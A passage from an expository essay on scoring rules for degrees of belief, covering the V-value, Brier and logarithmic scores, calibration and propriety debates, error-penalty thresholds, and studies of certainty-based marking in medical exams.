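V-value and the Brier score can disagree about averages, however, and Goldman's method relies on averages. Suppose a community's members believe the answers they favour to degree 0.8 and are right about 80 per cent of them. Their average V-value is 0.68. Now suppose they start treating whatever they think likely as certain. Their average V-value rises to 0.80, so by Goldman's definition the practice deserves credit, although nobody has learned anything. Their average Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.20. An evaluator who uses V-value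 to choose between practices should therefore check whether a gain comes from better information or only from firmer opinions.

A linear score is unsuitable for eliciting or guiding beliefs. A survey that paid respondents by V-value would encourage anyone who leaned slightly towards an answer to claim certainty. The survey could then no longer distinguish the informed from people with a hunch, or the misinformed from people who had guessed wrong.

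Patrick Maher, whom Joyce discusses, defended the absolute-value score as the natural way to measure inaccuracy, and pointed out that teachers in effect use it when they average marks. Joyce replies with the example of an archery target with diamond-shaped rings, which measures distance as the absolute-value score does. It would rank an arrow 9 inches low and 2 inches to the right above one 6 inches low and 6 inches to the right, because the first arrow's errors add up to 11 inches and the second's to 12. Measured with a ruler, the second arrow is closer to the centre. Archers use circles because no direction of error deserves special treatment. The example shows that the absolute-value score isn't the only natural measure, but it doesn't by itself show that the squared score is right.

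### Calibration

Scoring rules grade a belief against a single fact. Forecasters also ask how well a whole set of beliefs matches frequencies, which they call calibration. *How should we measure accuracy in epistemology?*, a post on a philosophy blog, defines someone as perfectly calibrated if each degree of belief she uses equals the share of truths among the claims she believes to that degree. For example, it rains on 80 per cent of the days for which a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 0.8 chance of rain.

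Few people are perfectly calibrated, so evaluators measure calibration error. They group claims by stated degree of belief and, for each group, square the gap between that degree of belief and the share of claims that are true. They then average the squared gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Some researchers average the gaps without squaring them.

With squared gaps, calibration error is one component of the Brier score. Take a group of claims that someone believes to degree *q*, of which a share *f* are true. Her average Brier score in that group is

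*f*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *f*)*q*² = (*q* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*).

This is the same algebra as before, with a frequency in place of her real degree of belief. The first term is the group's calibration error. The second is smallest when the group contains only truths or only falsehoods. In the 1970s the meteorologist Allan Murphy divided this second part again, which gives

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty.

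If a share *b* of all the claims is true, base-rate uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), which is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. Resolution is the average squared difference between *b* and the share of true claims in each group. It is high when a person's numbers sort the claims into mostly true and mostly false groups.

In a test of 100 claims, suppose 50 are true. Base-rate uncertainty is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One respondent says 0.5 every time. Another says 0.9 for half the claims, of which 80 per cent are true, and 0.1 for the other half, of which 20 per cent are true. She is slightly overconfident, with a calibration error of (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. Her resolution is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09, so her Brier score is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.17. The table adds other respondents for comparison.

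| Respondent | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 0.9 or 0.1, right 80% of the time | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Says 0.8 or 0.2, right 80% of the time | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Says 0.9 or 0.1, right 20% of the time | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Certain and always right | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Certain and always wrong | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

Calibration identifies the misinformed, but it cannot separate the informed from the uninformed. A respondent who always says 0.5 and one who knows everything both have a calibration error of 0, and the first is better calibrated than a respondent who is right 80 per cent of the time. Resolution cannot separate the informed from the misinformed, because it is equally high for someone who is certain and always right and someone who is certain and always wrong. An examiner needs both measures, and the Brier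 score combines them.

Anyone who knows the base rate can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which claims are true. If a test includes every claim and its negation, exactly half the claims are true, and Joyce notes that a person can then be sure of perfect calibration by assigning 0.5 to everything. Similarly, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of days. A language model may likewise be well calibrated with very little knowledge.

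A better-informed person can even be less well calibrated. The blog post borrows an example from Joyce with four claims, of which the first two are true. One person believes all four to degree 0.5 and is perfectly calibrated. Another believes them to degrees 1, 1, 0.1 and 0. She is almost omniscient, but the one claim she believes to degree 0.1 is false, so she is not perfectly calibrated. Part of the trouble is that the share of truths in a group of one claim can only be 0 or 1. If somebody never uses the same number twice, her calibration error is her Brier score. Evaluators therefore usually merge neighbouring numbers into bands before comparing them with frequencies.

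### Beliefs that undermine themselves

Philosophers want scores to be proper even when nobody is reporting a belief. Many of them work in accuracy-first epistemology, which combines veritism with decision theory and tries to derive the rules of rational belief from the value of accuracy.

Its best-known argument concerns coherence. Joyce imagines Jack, who believes a claim to degree 0.8 and its negation to degree 0.4, so his degrees of belief add up to 1.2. If we add the squared errors on the two, Jack scores 0.20 if the claim is true and 1.00 if it is false. Degrees of 0.7 and 0.3 would score 0.18 and 0.98, so they would bring Jack closer to the truth in either case. Given a strictly proper score that meets a few technical conditions, every incoherent set of beliefs has a coherent rival that scores better whatever the facts are, and no coherent set has such a rival. The argument fails if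 we use absolute distances instead. Jack's numbers and the alternative then tie, at 0.6 if the claim is true and 1.4 if it is false, and in the case of the die the incoherent beliefs score better.

So the argument needs a reason to exclude the absolute-value score other than that the score spoils the conclusion. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, concedes that propriety is hard to justify by thinking about inaccuracy alone. Two of the most common measures of distance, absolute distance and ordinary straight-line distance, are not proper.

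The usual justification goes back to David Lewis, who compared methods of forming beliefs with a magazine that rates consumer magazines. If the magazine you trust rates a competitor above itself, trusting it means switching to the competitor. Philosophers call degrees of belief modest if they give some alternative a better expected score than they give themselves. If V-value is the right measure of accuracy, the forecaster's degree of belief of 0.8 is modest, because she must expect 1 to be more accurate. Joyce compares her position to Moore's paradox, the oddity of believing "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is".

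Joyce then argues that a score should not make a degree of belief modest if there are circumstances in which it is clearly the rational one to have. Suppose someone knows only that a coin has a 0.8 chance of landing heads. She should believe to degree 0.8 that it will land heads, so a score gives the wrong result if she should expect to do better by it with a degree of belief of 1. Joyce argues that, for any coherent set of degrees of belief, a person could learn that the objective chances match it, so a reasonable score must be proper for every coherent set.

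This argument may not establish strict propriety, because someone has no reason to abandon her beliefs for an alternative with the same expected score. Pruss (2022) considers propriety quite plausible but finds strict propriety harder to defend, even though the arguments for coherence depend on it. Campbell-Moore and Levinstein prove in *Strict Propriety is Weak* that strict propriety follows from the weaker kind if moving closer to the truth always improves the score and the total is a sum of scores for single claims. The rule that gives everybody five points fails the first condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another way to exclude ties. If 0.8 is the only rational degree of belief for someone who knows the coin's chance, she cannot expect another number to score equally well, because switching to it would then be permissible.

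Calibration provides a separate argument for proper scores. Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s that if a man is always going to think the same way about yellow toadstools, it is best for his degree of belief that one is unwholesome to equal the proportion that are. The Encyclopedia describes how Williams and Pettigrew turned this into a test. If someone must believe three claims to the same degree, and two of them are true, a degree of belief of 2/3 should get the best score. The Brier score passes this test, but the absolute-value score fails because it gives the best score to a degree of belief of 1. Among continuous scores that add up over claims, exactly the strictly proper ones always pass.

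*How should we measure accuracy in epistemology?* reaches a similar result from Murphy's split. It requires that a person's distance from the truth always equal her distance from perfect calibration plus the distance from the truth that would remain if she were perfectly calibrated. Only strictly proper scores meet this requirement. The paper also finds that no measure of distance allows the two components to carry unequal weights.

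### Scores as averages over decisions

Levinstein prefers a practical justification, which uses a theorem that the statistician Mark Schervish published in 1989. Levinstein introduces the theorem with an example in which Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her payoffs are as follows.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | −1 | −2 |
| No umbrella | −4 | 0 |

If she believes to degree *x* that it will rain, her expected payoff is *x* − 2 if she takes the umbrella and −4*x* if she leaves it at home. She should take it if *x* is above 0.4. Leaving it at home is 3 worse than taking it if it rains, and taking it is 2 worse than leaving it if it stays dry. Levinstein rescales these losses to 0.6 and 0.4 and uses them to score her belief. If it rains and her degree of belief was 0.4 or lower, she loses 0.6. If it stays dry and her degree of belief was higher than 0.4, she loses 0.4.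 Otherwise she loses nothing.

This crude score is proper, because Alice can't expect any other number to lead to a better decision than her own. It isn't strictly proper, because 0.5 and 0.99 would both lead her to take the umbrella.

But Alice doesn't know in advance which decisions she will face. A cheap precaution may be worth taking at 0.05 and an expensive one only at 0.9. Levinstein therefore averages the losses over all possible cut-offs *c*, with a weight *m*(*c*) for how likely she is to face a decision with that cut-off and how much will be at stake. The penalties for a degree of belief *x* become

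- if the claim is true: the integral of (1 − *c*)*m*(*c*) from *c* = *x* to 1
- if the claim is false: the integral of *c* *m*(*c*) from *c* = 0 to *x*.

By Schervish's theorem, in Levinstein's version, every score built this way is proper, and strictly proper if the weight is positive practically everywhere. With a constant weight of 2, the integrals are (1 − *x*)² and *x*², which is the Brier score. With the weight 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which is largest near 0 and 1, the integrals are −ln *x* and −ln(1 − *x*), which is the logarithmic score written as a penalty.

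A bet gives the Brier score a concrete meaning. A ticket pays $2 if it rains, and its price is picked at random between $0 and $2. A forecaster whose degree of belief in rain is 0.8 should buy at any price below $1.60. Once the weather is known, her average loss over all prices, counting both money lost on tickets and profit missed by not buying, is exactly her Brier score in dollars. If she acted as though she were certain of rain, she would also buy at $1.90, where she expects to lose 30 cents. Exaggerating can't improve her expected score when the score reflects decisions like these, because any shift away from her real degree of belief changes her choice at some prices to one she expects to be worse. Every mixture of such decisions yields a proper score, so no mixture yields V-value, which is not proper.

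The proper score that suits a person depends on the decisions she expects to make. A homeowner who puts the chance of a fire this year at 1 per cent will pay far more for insurance than one who puts it at 0.01 per cent, so small differences near 0 matter a great deal, roughly as they do with the logarithmic score. Much closer to 0, differences stop mattering, because nobody acts differently on a chance of one in a million than on one in ten million. For most decisions about rain, the cut-offs, or probabilities at which a person would change her choice, are nearer the middle. Levinstein suggests using the spherical score for these decisions. It is also a proper score, and it gives more weight to cut-offs near 0.5.

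The theorem assumes that Alice maximises expected utility, that her beliefs and actions don't affect the weather, and that she attaches no value to believing something for its own sake. Levinstein acknowledges that people who want a purely epistemic measure won't be satisfied with one based on practical success.

Guesses can take the place of practical decisions. The Encyclopedia reports a proposal by Gabrielle Kerbel, building on work by Sophie Horowitz, in which a person guesses either that a claim is true or that an event of known chance will occur, and gets a point if her guess is right. Kerbel averages over all possible chances and shows that the resulting score is strictly proper. The average works out to half the Brier score again, subtracted from a constant.

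### Objections to propriety

In *When Propriety Is Improper*, Blackwell and Drucker (2017) argue that propriety is not a sound requirement. They accept a version of Lewis's point, that a person should not hold beliefs that do badly by her own measure of accuracy. But a person who does can fix this by changing either her beliefs or what she values. Someone who measures accuracy linearly and is certain about everything never expects to do better with other beliefs. An improper measure therefore doesn't make everyone modest, and Lewis's argument doesn't rule it out.

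They also deny Joyce's claim that every coherent set of beliefs could be the rational response to knowing the chances. A person who is certain that a claim has a chance of 1 and also certain that it is false has coherent beliefs, but no knowledge of chances could justify them. Nor could anyone rationally be certain that nobody now has any beliefs. And past events no longer have intermediate chances, so nobody can now learn that there is a 0.7 chance that Abraham Lincoln was assassinated.

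Joyce has an answer to the Lincoln example. If a score depends only on degrees of belief and truth values, it must treat a belief of 0.7 about Lincoln the same as one about a biased coin, and someone can know the chances of a coin. The other examples are stronger objections to the claim that every coherent set of degrees of belief could be rational. But they don't vindicate the absolute-value score, because one clear case, such as the coin or the die, is enough to count against it. Blackwell and Drucker allow that there may be good reasons to reject that score.

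Blackwell and Drucker's main argument concerns mistakes. Suppose a doctor believes in revising her opinions by Bayes' theorem but slips in the arithmetic and ends up at 0.9 when she should have reached 0.3. Once she notices the slip, surely she may move to 0.3. Yet calculated from her 0.9, the expected Brier score is 0.09 for staying and 0.45 for moving, and lower is better. Staying would have the better expected score under any strictly proper score, and they conclude that propriety is false.

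One reply is that noticing the slip gives the doctor new evidence, so she should revise her belief, and the calculation from 0.9 no longer applies. Blackwell and Drucker answer that this works only if she already had an opinion about what to believe if she discovered such a slip, and people can't be expected to foresee every mistake. Another reply is that propriety is meant for ideal reasoners. Blackwell and Drucker object that the requirement would then tell us little about ordinary people. Both answers have some force, but propriety probably isn't to blame. By V-value, the doctor would also expect to do worse at 0.3 than at 0.9, and best at 1. The example shows that, whichever score people use, they shouldn't rely on a belief they know is mistaken to decide whether to keep it.

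Blackwell and Drucker compare accuracy with practical decisions. A person's desires can be acceptable even if some intentions she might form would not be the best way to satisfy them. People are lazy or weak-willed, and we want to be able to criticise them for choosing badly by their own standards. Similarly, they argue, a measure of accuracy should allow for people whose beliefs are a poor way to achieve accuracy by that measure. This is an objection to requiring everyone's own values to take a proper form. It gives an employer or a survey designer no reason to use an improper score, because they choose the score themselves and want honest answers.

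Even a proper score can be a poor guide when holding a belief has other effects. Blackwell and Drucker describe Clara, an atheist scientist who can get a research grant only by sincerely becoming a Christian. She thinks the evidence supports atheism, but the grant would lead her to many more true beliefs. If accuracy is all that counts, she should convert. Most philosophers think this is the wrong verdict on what she ought to believe. Propriety doesn't prevent this verdict, because the usual expected scores compare beliefs about a fixed set of facts and leave out the effects of holding them.

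Researchers who study truthlikeness hold that some false answers are closer to the truth than others and that a measure of accuracy should reflect this. Oddie (2016), in *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, argues that their central principle is incompatible with propriety. The conflict doesn't affect yes/no questions, which have only one false answer.

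## How much an error should cost compared with not knowing

Proper scores all reward honesty, but they differ in how heavily they penalise a confident error. The difference reflects a choice that the American philosopher William James described in his 1896 lecture "The Will to Believe". People who want knowledge aim both to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false. These aims can conflict, because someone who believes more claims is less likely to miss a truth but more likely to make a mistake.

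James was answering the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who thought it wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James compared this advice to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. He too disliked being fooled, but he thought worse things could happen. He attributed the weight people give to finding truth and to avoiding error to their temperament.

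### The error penalty and the confidence threshold

Suppose a true belief scores 1, a false belief scores −L, and withholding judgement scores 0. The error penalty L is then the number of true beliefs needed to make up for one false belief, so at L = 2 it takes two.

If a person thinks a claim has a probability *p* of being true, her expected score for believing it is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × L = *p*(1 + L) − L.

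Withholding gives her 0 for certain, so belief pays only if *p* is above

t = L/(1 + L).

This confidence threshold, t, is 1/2 when L is 1, 2/3 when L is 2, 3/4 when L is 3 and 9/10 when L is 9. If errors carry no penalty, she should believe anything that has a chance of being true. The threshold stays below 1 for any finite L.

An examiner who dislikes negative marks can reward abstention instead. Adding L to every score and then dividing by 1 + L turns the scores 1, 0 and −L into 1, t and 0. Neither step changes a respondent's best choice or the ranking of people who faced the same questions, though students may mind losing a mark more than missing out on one. A third version counts penalties, so lower is better. With L = 3, the three versions look like this.

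| Version | Right | Abstains | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Cost of abstaining (lower is better) | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

Engineers know the version with costs as Chow's rule. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern-recognition systems, which sort inputs such as handwritten characters into classes and may reject an input they cannot place. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the idea of assigning a cost to each rejection and minimising the total expected cost. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the system should name the most likely class only when that class's probability is above the threshold t = 1 − *c*.

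Suppose a misread postcode costs a sorting office 50 pence, and passing the letter to a clerk costs 5 pence. Then *c* is 0.1, and the machine should act on its own reading only if it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. Compared with calling the clerk, a correct reading saves 5 pence and a misreading costs 45 pence more, so L is 9. The machine doesn't need to know the exact probability, only whether it is above 0.9. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point with a rejection cost of 0.2, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8.

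Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. Suppose that raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 makes the machine reject another 1 per cent of letters. Each of those letters had about a 20 per cent chance of being misread, so the error rate falls by about 0.2 percentage points. Adding up these reductions from the current threshold to the top of the scale gives the error rate, so nobody has to check the machine's readings.

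All this assumes that the machine's probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, a machine that is overconfident about sevens could use a stricter threshold for them. People have the same problem: at L = 3, someone who believes a set of claims to degree 0.8 expects to gain 0.2 per claim by answering, but if only 70 per cent of them are true, she loses 0.2 per claim.

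### When to believe something outright

The Lockean thesis needs a threshold for outright belief, which can be derived from the penalty for error. In *Dr. Truthlove*, Easwaran (2015) adds R for each true belief a person holds and subtracts W for each false one. The threshold is then W/(R + W), or L/(1 + L) where L = W/R. Easwaran credits the basic idea to James.

His title character loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods. She has written a book and believes every claim in it, but she also believes that the book contains at least one mistake, because every earlier book on the subject did. Her beliefs cannot all be true. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, and many have concluded that she must give something up.

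Easwaran disagrees, and a race between three equally matched horses shows why. Each horse has a 2/3 chance of losing. If L is 1.5, the threshold for belief is 0.6, so a person should believe of each horse that it will lose, even though one of them has to win. However the race ends, she will be right twice and wrong once, so her inconsistent beliefs will score 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, while withholding on all three would score 0. If L is above 2, she does better to withhold.

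Joyce objected that the absolute-value score could favour a set of certainties that cannot all be right. Easwaran accepts a similar result for outright belief, which is easier to accept if believing something doesn't mean being certain of it. For example, a person makes no mistake in thinking that each horse in a race will probably lose, even though one of them will win.

Dorst derives the same threshold in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, but he wants to use it to reduce belief to a high degree of belief. Easwaran instead thinks that beliefs are the real states of mind and that degrees of belief are only a convenient summary of them. If a true belief is worth 1 and a false one −2, Dorst's threshold is 2/3.

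Dorst also argues, against James, that the penalty for an error can be unreasonably small. Suppose a true belief scores 1 and a false one loses L, where L is less than 1. A person could then believe both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails. Exactly one of these beliefs would be true, so her total would be 1 − L, which is above zero. Dorst rejects this as a way to pursue accuracy and so requires L to be greater than 1. Easwaran also finds the result strange and assumes that L is at least 1.

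### The prices that familiar scores imply

V-value, the Brier score and the logarithmic score have no explicit error penalty, but each implies one. If only three degrees of belief in an answer are allowed (1, 0.5 and 0), the penalty is what a person loses by being sure and wrong, divided by what she gains by being sure and right, both compared with withholding. The figures in this part are an original calculation, not a published result. They also cover the spherical score, which on a yes/no question is the degree of belief in the true answer divided by the square root of the sum of the squares of the two degrees of belief.

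| Score | Sure and right | Withholds | Sure and wrong | Implied L | Implied t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-value | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Spherical | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.71 |
| Brier (lower is better) | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Logarithmic | 0 | −0.69 | −∞ | infinite | 1 |

V-value is the version that gives a credit of 0.5 for abstaining. The Brier score is Chow's version with a penalty of 0.25 for withholding. It penalizes a confident error four times as much as withholding, because the error is twice as far from the truth as withholding is and the score squares the distance.

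Any strictly proper score that treats "yes" and "no" alike implies an L above 1. Under such a score, a person whose degree of belief is 0.5 must expect a worse score from claiming certainty than from saying 0.5. Claiming certainty gives her an even chance of the gain or the loss, so the loss has to be larger than the gain. With V-value, L is exactly 1, so she is indifferent between claiming certainty and saying 0.5.

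The implied threshold, t, can also be understood in terms of decisions. Levinstein described proper scores as averages over decisions with different cut-offs. For a score that treats "yes" and "no" alike, t is the average of the cut-offs above 0.5, using the score's own weights. The Brier score weights all cut-offs equally, so its t is 0.75, the midpoint between 0.5 and 1.

At other degrees of belief, the Brier and logarithmic scores make the possible loss larger relative to the possible gain as a person becomes more confident. Under the Brier score, someone who moves from 0.5 to 0.6 could lose about 1.2 times as much as she could gain. If she moves to 0.9, the ratio is about 2.3. Under the logarithmic score, it is about 2.7 at 0.9, 5.7 at 0.99 and 9 at 0.999, and it grows without limit as she approaches certainty. Under V-value, the ratio is always 1, however confident she is.

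The five respondents' scores show how much L, the penalty for a wrong conviction, matters. Each score here is the number of right convictions minus L times the number of wrong ones.

| Respondent | Right | Wrong | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 2 | −6 |
| Cleo | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eli | 0 | 10 | −10 | −30 |

Ben scores higher than Cleo and Dev at L = 1, the penalty implied by V-value, but lower than both at L = 3, the penalty implied by the Brier score. He ties with Cleo at L = 1.25 and with Dev at L = 1.5. At L = 1.5 the threshold t is 0.6, the same as the share of questions Ben gets right. Someone who answers everything scores higher than someone who answers nothing only if her share of correct answers is above t.

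Under the logarithmic score, Ben and Eli tie at minus infinity, although Ben knows six things and Eli knows none. A person with a thousand right answers would also score minus infinity after a single error made with complete certainty. An examiner who uses this score should therefore stop respondents from stating a probability of 0 or 1.

### Is there one right price?

James thought no one could prove by argument that an anxious person is right, and a bold person wrong, about how bad error is compared with not knowing. He considered Clifford's horror of error a feeling, which Clifford had no more right to impose on others than they had to impose theirs on him. But he thought it wise to wait for evidence where nothing forces a decision, as with most scientific questions. He defended believing ahead of the evidence mainly where waiting could mean losing something valuable, as with some friendships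 that begin only because one person trusts the other first.

James's exception suggests that the penalty for an error, compared with not knowing, should depend on the situation, and practical decisions support this. The friend who tells a man on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe saves him a phone call if she is right and may cause serious bleeding if she is wrong. If the bleeding would be a thousand times as bad as the phone call, she should keep quiet unless she is more than 99.9 per cent sure. If he asks her whether the pharmacy closes at six, being about 70 per cent sure may be enough. The harm of withholding an answer matters too, because "I don't know" helps him less when there is no pharmacist to call. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) similarly states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that can vary from case to case.

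One could object that a measure of knowledge should leave out these practical consequences. The friend's belief is false to the same degree whether or not the man takes the tablets. If stakes set the threshold for belief, she could also stop believing that the drugs are safe together because somebody asked her to bet a lot on it, without learning anything about medicine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* explains that veritists count false belief, but not harm to a patient, as epistemically bad in itself.

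The objection shows that a purely epistemic penalty for error shouldn't be based on stakes, but it doesn't provide another basis. A veritist can agree that truth is good and error bad without knowing how many truths make up for one error. Dorst's coin example sets a minimum penalty without appealing to practical consequences, but it sets no maximum, so the penalty could be 1.1 or 100.

Dorst thinks that the penalty for a wrong answer varies with the question, for reasons of inquiry rather than practical harm. In one example, Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery, and 520 other people hold one each. Steve will probably lose, and Dorst would say so if asked whether Steve will win or lose, but he would still answer "Steve" if asked who will win. He explains that a wrong name is less serious when the question requires a name. If the penalty for a wrong name drops from 2 to 0.923,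 the threshold falls just below 0.48, and "Steve" becomes the answer to give. But if a study gave a new particle a 90 per cent chance of existing, Dorst would not yet say he believes in it.

Dorst argues that people who say "I think Steve will win" aren't just politely playing along with the question, because when asked who they are sure will win, they say they aren't sure of anyone. His examples are good evidence that people's willingness to say "I think" varies with the question, but weaker evidence that an error about the lottery is less of an error, since Steve's chance of winning, and a sensible person's degree of belief in it, stay at 0.48 throughout.

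This is an advantage of asking for degrees of belief. The friend can say that she is 85 per cent sure, and the man can decide whether that is enough for him. Someone has to decide how heavily to penalise an error compared with not knowing only when answers are all-or-nothing, or when an evaluator wants a single total. It is then reasonable to base the penalty on what the answers are for, and only fair to announce it before anyone answers. An evaluator can also check which results depend on the penalty, and among the five respondents only Ben's place does.

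### Certainty-based marking

Some teachers have penalized confident errors in real exams. According to *Confidence Based Marking*, University College London (UCL) introduced confidence-based marking, also called certainty-based marking, in 1994. Its main advocate is the physiologist Tony Gardner-Medwin. Students answer each question and choose a certainty level of 1, 2 or 3. The online-learning platform Moodle offers the same scheme, with the following marks.

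| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 |

No answer earns 0. As Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking* explains, the levels don't rely on words such as "very sure", which mean different things to different people. The marks themselves tell students when to use each level. For a student whose answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected marks are

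- level 1: *p*
- level 2: 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2
- level 3: 3*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 6.

Level 2 is better than level 1 if 4*p* − 2 > *p*, that is, if *p* > 2/3. Level 3 is better than level 2 if 9*p* − 6 > 4*p* − 2, that is, if *p* > 4/5. The error penalty gives the same thresholds. Moving from level 1 to level 2 adds one mark if the answer is right and subtracts two if it is wrong, so L is 2 and t is 2/3. Moving from level 2 to level 3 also adds one mark if the answer is right but subtracts four if it is wrong, so L is 4 and t is 4/5.

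A student who expects to be right 70 per cent of the time therefore lowers her expected mark by claiming more or less certainty than she has. The scheme is a coarse version of a strictly proper score, because students who are 85 per cent and 99 per cent sure should both choose level 3. It also assumes that students want the highest expected mark. A student who needs three more marks to pass and has one question left should choose level 3 however unsure she is.

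A wrong answer at level 1 loses no marks, so students have no reason to leave a question blank, and uninformed students are identified by their choice of level 1. On ten true/false questions, Dev would guess at level 1 every time and could expect 5 marks. Cleo could expect 7.5 and Ana 20, while Ben would score −6 and Eli −60. Compared with guessing at level 1, a confident right answer gains 2.5 marks and a confident wrong one loses 6.5. The scheme's overall penalty for a confident error on a true/false question is the ratio of that loss to that gain, L = 2.6, which is slightly lower than the Brier score implies.

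Gardner-Medwin (2005), in *Confidence-Based Marking*, gives an educational reason for making marks depend on certainty. Able students can do well in ordinary exams by writing down their first idea, which rewards superficial learning. If certainty affects their marks, they gain by asking what supports an answer and what counts against it. He also criticises the simpler practice of giving +1 for a right true/false answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under this rule a student should answer whenever she leans either way, but cautious students, and those who take advice against guessing literally, leave questions blank. A student who is 70 per cent sure and abstains gives up an expected 0.4 marks. Gardner-Medwin reports no sign of gender bias among students who had practised with certainty-based marking, though people often worry that it favours men.

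### What the exams showed

*Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) gives the most detailed evidence, from 17 medical exams at UCL. Each exam had 250 to 300 true/false questions, and more than 300 first- or second-year students sat it after practising certainty-based marking. Gardner-Medwin marked every paper both by this scheme and by the number of right answers.

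He then compared the reliability of the two kinds of marks. If an exam measures something stable about a student, her score on the odd-numbered questions should predict her score on the even-numbered ones. The correlation between the two halves averaged 0.814 with ordinary marks and 0.859 with certainty-based ones. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how far the answers reflect a single underlying ability, rose from 88.7 to 92.4 per cent with certainty-based marks. In the bottom third of each class, where examiners decide who fails, the correlation between halves rose from 0.428 to 0.560.

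If some students are bolder than others, their boldness will show in both halves of the exam, which can make marks reliable without measuring knowledge. Gardner-Medwin therefore checked how well certainty-based marks on one half predicted the number of right answers on the other. They predicted it slightly better than the number of right answers on the first half did, with a correlation of 0.829 against 0.814. In the bottom third, the correlation rose from 0.428 to 0.460. So temperament doesn't explain all of the extra reliability, although the gain in predicting right answers is much smaller than the gain in reliability.

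When a student's share of right answers at a certainty level was too high or too low for that level, Gardner-Medwin adjusted these results by recalculating the marks as if the student had chosen the best level. This raised scores by 1.2 per cent on average and ensured that no student could fail merely because she had misjudged her own certainty. The figures therefore don't show how the scheme would have performed with its full penalties. These students, who faced a steep penalty and had plenty of practice, were more often underconfident than overconfident. The adjustment added more than 2 per cent to the scores on 18 per cent of papers because of underconfidence, and on 3.1 per cent because of overconfidence.

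Students complained about how the marks looked. Gardner-Medwin (2013), in *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores*, notes that a student who gets 80 per cent of the answers right typically earns only about 50 per cent of the maximum. This doesn't mean her judgement is bad, because if she were equally sure of every answer, she would average 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 marks out of 3, or 40 per cent. She earns the other 10 points by telling her reliable answers from her doubtful ones.

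Gardner-Medwin's remedy is to add a bonus, which can be negative, to the ordinary percentage. The bonus is a tenth of the difference between the student's average certainty-based mark and the average she would have earned by using one suitable certainty level throughout. For the student with 80 per cent right answers, it is 0.1 × (1.5 − 1.2) = 0.03, so she scores 83 per cent. In the 17 exams, adding the bonus raised the rank correlation between scores on odd and even questions from 0.80 to 0.86, close to the 0.87 for the full certainty-based mark. He calculates that an ordinary exam would need 57 per cent more questions for the same gain. Bonuses in the exams were typically between 2 and 5 per cent. Students who tested themselves online while still learning the material often got negative bonuses, because they were confident of things that were false.

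Other teachers want smaller penalties for errors. One is Lael, who liked the idea of asking students how sure they were but said in *Certainty Based Marking*, a post on Moodle's forum, that accuracy mattered less for these students than it does in medicine. The request is reasonable, but smaller penalties can remove the reason for having three levels of certainty.

Rashidi, Rezaei and Meysamie (2025), in *Comparison of Certainty-Based Marking (CBM) and Number Right Scoring (NRS)*, marked ten epidemiology exams at Tehran University of Medical Sciences using both methods. As at UCL, a right answer earned 1, 2 or 3 marks, depending on the certainty level the student chose, but a wrong one lost only 0, 1 or 2. They chose this scale because they thought heavier penalties would scare students away from the highest level. The expected marks for the three levels are *p*, 3*p* − 1 and 5*p* − 2, which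 are all equal when *p* is 0.5. The highest level is best when *p* is above 0.5, and the lowest is best when it is below. A student therefore has no reason to choose the middle level, and one who is 55 per cent sure should claim the same certainty as one who knows the answer.

The analysis covered 935 second-year students, whose results didn't count towards their progress. The average score out of 20 was 12.27 with certainty-based marking and 13.09 with ordinary marking. Of the 794 students who passed with ordinary marking, 85 failed with certainty-based marking, and of the 141 who failed with ordinary marking, 34 passed. The pass rate fell from 84.9 to 79.5 per cent. The study's conclusion that average scores and pass rates were higher with certainty-based marking contradicts its own results.

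The results also don't show that the right students changed places. Rashidi and colleagues suggest that those who dropped below the pass mark may have been guessing, but acknowledge that they had no independent measure of competence to check this. They also kept the traditional pass mark of 10 for both kinds of marking. Because certainty-based marks were lower overall, some students would have failed even if the two methods had ranked everyone identically.

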